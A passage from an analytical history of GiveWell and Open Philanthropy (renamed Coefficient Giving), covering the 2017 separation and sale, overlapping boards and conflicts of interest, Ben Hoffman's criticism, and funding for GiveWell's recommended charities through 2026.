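The organization has since rewritten the essay as an explainer, which Jeremy Klemin announced in the newsletter that introduced the name Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* keeps the $1 million example almost unchanged, but now adds a caution. Staff suspect that their models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and failed bets can have real downsides, so uncertainty can be a practical reason to choose the safer grant. This partly addresses the problem of mistaking a 5% chance for a 10% chance.

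Other passages are more cautious too. In 2016 Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy would fail. Coefficient Giving now expects some grants to achieve nothing, many to do about as well as predicted and a few to do disproportionate good. It still doesn't require strong evidence, but it asks for clear goals and won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. It looks for people with strong track records, and its grant investigators forecast the odds of success and check the results. Its historical examples now include the polio vaccine instead of the conservative legal movement.

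The organization can now also name hits of its own. It began funding David Baker's work on protein design in 2017, seven years before he shared a Nobel Prize, and it was the first major funder of the movement to loosen American zoning rules so that more homes can be built. It also paid for campaigns that got more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. Its disappointments include gene drives against malaria (a way of spreading a chosen gene through wild mosquitoes), which have not yet saved lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness, where the government never authorized most of the proposed funding.

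Naming failures is an improvement, but readers can't calculate a hit rate from a handful of chosen examples. The account also leaves out a doubt that staff once published about the hens. Davis wrote in 2018 that much or all of the American success may have been inevitable after the first pledges, which came before the project's money. OpenAI is not listed among the hits or the disappointments. The discussion of friends, bubbles and conflicts of interest no longer appears, although the organization still relies heavily on the judgment of specialists with close ties to their fields.

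### GiveWell widens its own search

In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky said that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had in some ways "opposite philosophies". The difference narrowed in February 2019, when GiveWell announced that it would consider anything in global health and development that might be among the most cost-effective options, including attempts to change government policy. It would now make a best guess at how a program compared with its top charities, rather than ask whether the program met its criteria, and it expected subjective judgment to play a larger part. Hassenfeld wrote that GiveWell was excellent at evaluating empirical research but had "yet to demonstrate" good judgment where there was less research.

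GiveWell had already tried this on a small scale. *GiveWell is exploring giving opportunities that are more difficult to measure* (Cheney, 2019) described a $1.3 million grant to a center that works to get the most dangerous pesticides off the market. Swallowing pesticide accounts for at least one in eight suicides. No randomized trial supported the idea, but Sri Lanka provided considerable evidence for it, since suicides there fell after the country banned some of the worst products.

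A reader named Ernest worried that contentious policy work would hurt GiveWell's reputation for rigor, and suggested doing it under another name. GiveWell had renamed Labs five years earlier for much the same reason. GiveWell's staff replied to Ernest that they might need to distinguish the new work but did not yet know how.

GiveWell's staff said important differences remained. GiveWell would still examine each giving opportunity intensively, while Open Philanthropy chose causes, hired program officers and relied heavily on their judgment to find hits. GiveWell would also keep publishing its full reasoning so that donors could check it, with limited exceptions for confidential or sensitive material. It would continue to focus on global health and development, leaving animal welfare and the far future to Open Philanthropy.

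In a podcast recorded in January 2026, Hassenfeld said GiveWell had become a more active funder that tries to shape opportunities as well as find them. For example, it had invited proposals for devices that add chlorine to piped water, and was paying for pilots in several African countries to learn which models worked.

This has brought harder measurement problems. One grant helped a government stock a pneumonia drug, and the share of health facilities carrying it rose from about 48% to 90%. But the government was already working on this, so GiveWell found it hard to say how much the grant had added. Open Philanthropy had the same difficulty with its advocacy grants, and GiveWell has responded differently, by starting to publish detailed reviews comparing past grants with its original expectations. GiveWell reported in *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* that twelve days after releasing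 the first two reviews, it found an error in one of its impact estimates, rechecked both and posted the corrections.

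## The 2017 separation: staff, leadership, money and control

By 2016 GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project were one legal entity with two working teams. At a board meeting that June, Hassenfeld counted 15 people on the project, 15 on GiveWell's own work and eight operations staff who served both, according to a rough transcript in Rice's *June 2016 GiveWell board meeting* (2016). GiveWell (2017) reported that it spent $5.5 million on operations in 2016, including $3.5 million on the project. GiveWell had planned to move the project's staff to a new entity by the end of 2016, but it missed that target and set a new one of mid-2017.

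In June 2015 Good Ventures was covering half of the project's costs and GiveWell had to find the rest, according to GiveWell's *Attachment C Open Phil roles and responsibilities* (2015). By early 2017 GiveWell described the project as fully funded by Good Ventures, so a split would not leave the project short of money.

In June 2016, one director worried that GiveWell would lose momentum because so much of its effort had gone into the Open Philanthropy Project, which was leaving. Hassenfeld answered that most of the big donors didn't know the project existed and loved GiveWell for its charity recommendations. Karnofsky said he would be fine with GiveWell finding one new charity every ten years.

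### Why both sides wanted to separate

Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, wrote that if GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project had met for the first time that year, they would not have chosen to merge. They used different criteria and processes, and by 2016 most staff worked entirely or almost entirely on one or the other. Besides the old aim of separate brands, he wanted separate finances, so that a donor could easily support one without the other. He also thought the project could do more good under a different legal form.

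GiveWell explained more briefly that the separation would preserve its mission, make its focus clearer, and formally recognize how the two teams already worked. The two accounts agree closely, which is not surprising, since Karnofsky led the project and was also co-executive director of GiveWell until the split.

### The sale

GiveWell sold the project's assets, including intellectual property, to Open Philanthropy Project LLC, a company formed as a potential buyer. Three GiveWell directors expected to have roles there: Tuna as a manager and funder, Karnofsky as a manager and employee, and Hassenfeld as a manager and consultant. GiveWell therefore excluded both of its founders and its largest donor from the discussions and votes on the sale.

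A sub-committee of four other directors, Tim Ogden, Rob Reich, Jake Gibson and Phil Steinmeyer, handled the decision. GiveWell hired outside lawyers to advise it and a valuation firm to estimate what the assets would sell for on the open market. The sub-committee negotiated a term sheet, and on 25 April 2017 the directors without conflicts approved the main terms unanimously. They set the price at $2.65 million, which they judged to be fair market value. Ogden and Sarah Ward, GiveWell's director of operations, then negotiated the final agreements. The sale closed on 31 May and the separation took effect the next day.

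These precautions were sensible, but Ward, one of GiveWell's two final negotiators, was about to work for the buyer as well. GiveWell had already announced that Ward would temporarily run operations for both organizations after the split.

GiveWell normally publishes audio of its board meetings, but it withheld much of the discussion of the sale, citing confidentiality obligations. It cut 55 minutes and 33 seconds from the recording of the March meeting. It did not record the April meeting and published detailed minutes instead (GiveWell, 2017). The term sheet attached to those minutes is redacted, as GiveWell noted on its page for the June meeting. Outsiders can therefore learn the price and the procedure but cannot read the agreed terms.

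The price was more than the roughly $2 million GiveWell spent on its own operations in 2016. Good Ventures also still owed GiveWell, in effect, for running the project. Its last grant for that purpose had run out in September 2016, and GiveWell's *Revenue projections and current assets* (2017) shows that Good Ventures had not yet committed to another when the sale closed. Good Ventures later gave GiveWell $2,453,548, an amount chosen to reflect the project's costs over its last eight months at GiveWell.

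GiveWell's policy is to give away unrestricted money it does not need. In March 2017 the board amended the policy to let GiveWell wait up to a year before applying it to the proceeds of an unusual transaction. In June 2018 the board voted to give $1.75 million to top charities, according to GiveWell's *Minutes for the June 18, 2018 Meeting of The Clear Fund* (2018). The minutes do not link that money to the sale, but GiveWell had expected that the sale might trigger the policy.

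In the summer after the sale, directors filled in their annual declarations and identified past project transactions with actual or apparent conflicts of interest. The board discussed them in October, but GiveWell's *Minutes for the October 30, 2017 Meeting of The Clear Fund* (2017) are redacted where the outcome should appear. GiveWell has not published the underlying review either, so outsiders can't tell how serious the conflicts were.

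### Who went where

Fifteen employees, including Karnofsky, left GiveWell for the new company. About nine others stayed on GiveWell's payroll but continued to do some work for the new company. GiveWell had employed 35 people earlier in the year, so these nine were about half of those who stayed. Hassenfeld became GiveWell's sole executive director and continued to spend 10–20% of his time on the Open Philanthropy Project.

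These employees recorded their hours, and each organization paid for the time it used, plus overhead. GiveWell said protections were in place to make sure it received fair value, and Karnofsky said they would ensure that GiveWell received more than it gave. Most people's work hardly changed.

Neither announcement gave Karnofsky a new job title. GiveWell called him an employee of the company and a member of its Board of Managers, which is similar to a board of directors. At the June 2016 meeting, a director had described him as the project's CEO in practice, and Coefficient Giving now calls him a co-founder and former CEO. Berger became sole chief executive in July 2023, and Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024. The AI company Anthropic later hired him, according to the *Holden Karnofsky* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

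### Why the project became an LLC

The obvious alternative to a limited liability company (LLC) was a private foundation. Gifts towards a foundation's running costs would have been tax-deductible, but the law would have limited the staff time it could spend on opportunities outside 501(c)(3) tax-exempt charities. An LLC had no such limits, and Karnofsky judged that this freedom mattered more than the lost deduction.

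The project had occasionally gone beyond ordinary charity. It had recommended an investment in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat substitutes, and funding for housing advocacy by Greater Greater Washington, a 501(c)(4) group. Such groups are tax-exempt, but donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. As an LLC, the project could go further, and Karnofsky could imagine recommending support for district attorney candidates who favored criminal justice reform.

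The LLC would employ staff but would recommend grants rather than make them itself. The money would come from Good Ventures or from donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors suggest where the money goes. Karnofsky expected the vast majority of the recommended grants to go to ordinary charities, so the tax cost fell mainly on the project's own running expenses. The loss of public information was also limited, because the non-profits making the grants would still file tax returns. The LLC, however, would not file the forms in which American charities report their finances and leaders' pay. Rice had worried in 2016 that a separate project might also stop releasing the kind of detail found in GiveWell's board recordings.

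The company pledged to give any profits from its first three years to GiveWell's top charities. This probably cost it nothing, because Karnofsky expected no profit and hardly any revenue, but it offered some reassurance that nobody would get rich from assets a charity had built up. Even Reich, one of the directors who negotiated the arrangement, found it odd, and later described it as "a nonprofit giving birth to a for-profit entity" (Reich 2019).

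### Overlapping boards

Tuna and Karnofsky stayed on GiveWell's board after the sale, and Hassenfeld joined them on the LLC's board with Moskovitz and Berger. Three of the LLC's five board members were therefore also GiveWell directors. GiveWell's board had more outsiders, but Gibson and Steinmeyer had resigned by its 6 June meeting, mainly to make the board a more manageable size, according to GiveWell's *Minutes for the June 6, 2017 Meeting of The Clear Fund* (2017).

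In early 2019 Hassenfeld proposed cutting the board from eight members to five, and three directors resigned: Reich, Brigid Slipka and Tom Rutledge. Reich wrote that board meetings were too often only "the performance of meeting legal obligations", and that a smaller board would be less likely to play a serious role. His other reasons included new professional duties and a belief that directors should rotate. Slipka objected to who would remain. In a letter published by GiveWell (2019), she pointed out that two of the five would be the co-founders and a third would be the main funder, who also funded Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy. She called this "a tightening of control", but she counted the split itself among GiveWell's achievements.

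Hassenfeld replied that a smaller board would be more focused and more intensely engaged, and that GiveWell would keep the decision under review. He did not answer Slipka's point about the funder.

GiveWell's *Changes in Board Membership (April 2019)* (2019) lists the five board members as Ogden, Tuna, Karnofsky, Julia Wise and Hassenfeld. Tuna, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld, whom GiveWell had considered too conflicted to vote on the sale in 2017, now made up a majority of its board. Under the same rule, only Ogden and Wise could have voted on another such agreement between the two organizations.

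The overlap later shrank but has not ended. Karnofsky left GiveWell's board on 1 June 2023. The board appointed James McClave and Daniela Amodei, Karnofsky's fiancée at the time of the OpenAI grant, as directors the same day, according to GiveWell's *Resolution for Board Vote* (2023). GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* also mentions a director, Norma Altshuler, who was a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy. According to GiveWell, Tuna still sat on its board in December 2025, and Hassenfeld sat on Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving's *Cari Tuna* still lists her roles at both organizations.

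The two organizations planned to share their office at least until the lease ended in March 2019, and the LLC would donate the space GiveWell used. By December 2025 GiveWell described their staff and finances as separate, but neither organization seems to have announced when the last shared employee stopped working for both.

### Hoffman's criticism and the $50 million cap

Ben Hoffman had worked at GiveWell for a year and left on good terms. While the project was still part of GiveWell, he argued that the problem was who was advising whom. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, he called it "weird and surprising" that a foundation that GiveWell advised, with around ten billion dollars to give, did not fully fund GiveWell's top charities.

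In *GiveWell*, the last post in a series, Hoffman argued that GiveWell had a serious conflict of interest. It presented itself to the public as a neutral judge of charities, but it also advised Good Ventures on how much to give them, taking Good Ventures' interests into account. He wanted GiveWell to leave that advice to the Open Philanthropy Project. If it could not, he thought it should become a department of the project or of Good Ventures and warn other donors about the conflict.

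He also complained that because Good Ventures kept the money and could reject any grant, the project's staff had an incentive to recommend what they thought it would accept rather than what they thought best. He said Good Ventures could avoid this by hiring the staff openly, giving them money without conditions, or spending the money some other way. He argued that holding money back for the project's future grants was itself a funding decision, which the project should have to justify by the same standard as a grant to a top charity.

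A GiveWell employee named Catherine replied in the comments. She thanked him, said she had not had time to review all of it, and asked whether he had a specific question. She briefly defended GiveWell's view on sharing costs with other donors, but did not address the conflict of interest.

The 2016 decision on top charities illustrates his concern. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended that Good Ventures give these charities $50 million. Berger and Hassenfeld recommended the same amount. Hassenfeld was therefore helping to limit a donor's gifts to the charities his own organization promoted, in a year when GiveWell estimated that it had left more than $100 million of very strong opportunities unfunded. The cap was not a large cut, though, because the roughly $70 million Good Ventures gave in 2015 included an unusual $25 million grant to GiveDirectly.

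Karnofsky's reasoning was based on the "last dollar", meaning the money that Good Ventures would spend last if it saved it now. He imagined four ways that dollar might do five times as much good as a dollar given to the top charities. For example, the project might find enormous opportunities to reduce risks from AI, or conclude that helping animals mattered far more than it had thought. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one was 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. Even if the saved money achieved nothing otherwise, it would on average do about 1.7 times as much good (0.34 × 5) as giving now.

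With a fivefold payoff, saving comes out ahead even if each possibility has only a 5.4% chance, so the odds matter less than they may seem to. But the fivefold figure was only an illustration, and Karnofsky called his conclusion a "very tentative, unstable guess". Taken alone, that conclusion implied giving the top charities as little as possible. He settled on $50 million because he did not want to cut support sharply because of a view that might soon change, and he was uncomfortable betting almost everything on unconventional causes.

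After the split, an organization separate from GiveWell was formally responsible for the decision, as Hoffman had wanted. But GiveWell's chief executive sat on that organization's board, and Good Ventures still had the final say over its own money.

### From $50 million to $1 billion

Support for GiveWell's recommendations has since risen and fallen with the funder's assets and its view of other uses for the money. Open Philanthropy allocated $350 million for 2022, then in October 2023 committed $300 million over three years, an average of $100 million a year. GiveWell (2025) had not expected the money to continue after 2025, but on 8 December 2025 Coefficient Giving's board approved a further $175 million for 2026. GiveWell's announcement does not mention whether Hassenfeld, who sits on that board, took part in the decision.

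Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains the increase. Good Ventures' assets had grown by about half since the end of 2023, and Coefficient Giving's staff had changed how they compared their own estimates with GiveWell's. Researchers from the two organizations had assessed samples of each other's grants. Coefficient Giving rated GiveWell's grants 1.11 times as cost-effective as GiveWell did. It rated its own grants roughly three times as cost-effective as GiveWell did, up from 1.27 times in a similar exercise in 2022. GiveWell was much more sceptical about how often policy work succeeds and how long its effects last.

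Coefficient Giving gave both teams' views equal weight and raised its general correction from 1.18 to 1.6, which increased its estimate of the value of GiveWell's recommendations by about 36%. It also values health benefits 25% more than GiveWell does, relative to income, and it raised its estimate of the health share of GiveWell's benefits from 50% to 77%. This added about 6%, for a total increase of 44%. Staff said they were probably mildly biased towards their own work and were trying to be slightly more generous to GiveWell than the calculation required.

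This partly meets the equal standard that Hoffman had asked for. It is also good evidence that GiveWell's judgment remained independent, since its researchers valued their partner's grants at about a third of what the partner did. But different people studied different grants in 2022 and 2025, so the growth in the gap may not mean much.

On 23 July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes this as a one-off surge. Staff expected Good Ventures and other donors to have much more to give in future and wanted charities to start growing now. That forecast depended on "extremely volatile assets". Good Ventures also preferred to spend faster. A lesser reason was that advanced AI might make the world so much richer that it would need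 less global health funding later.

GiveWell now depends far more on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In 2024 GiveWell raised $415 million, about a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy and $307 million from other donors. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expects its total grantmaking for 2026 to approach or exceed $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving alone has promised. GiveWell caps funding from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving at 20% of its operating expenses, but the cap does not apply to the money it directs to charities.

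The organizations also still make some of their largest grants together. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which GiveWell supplied $64 million. GiveWell had researched and recommended the grant, which went to the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveWell's first choice of charity in 2011.
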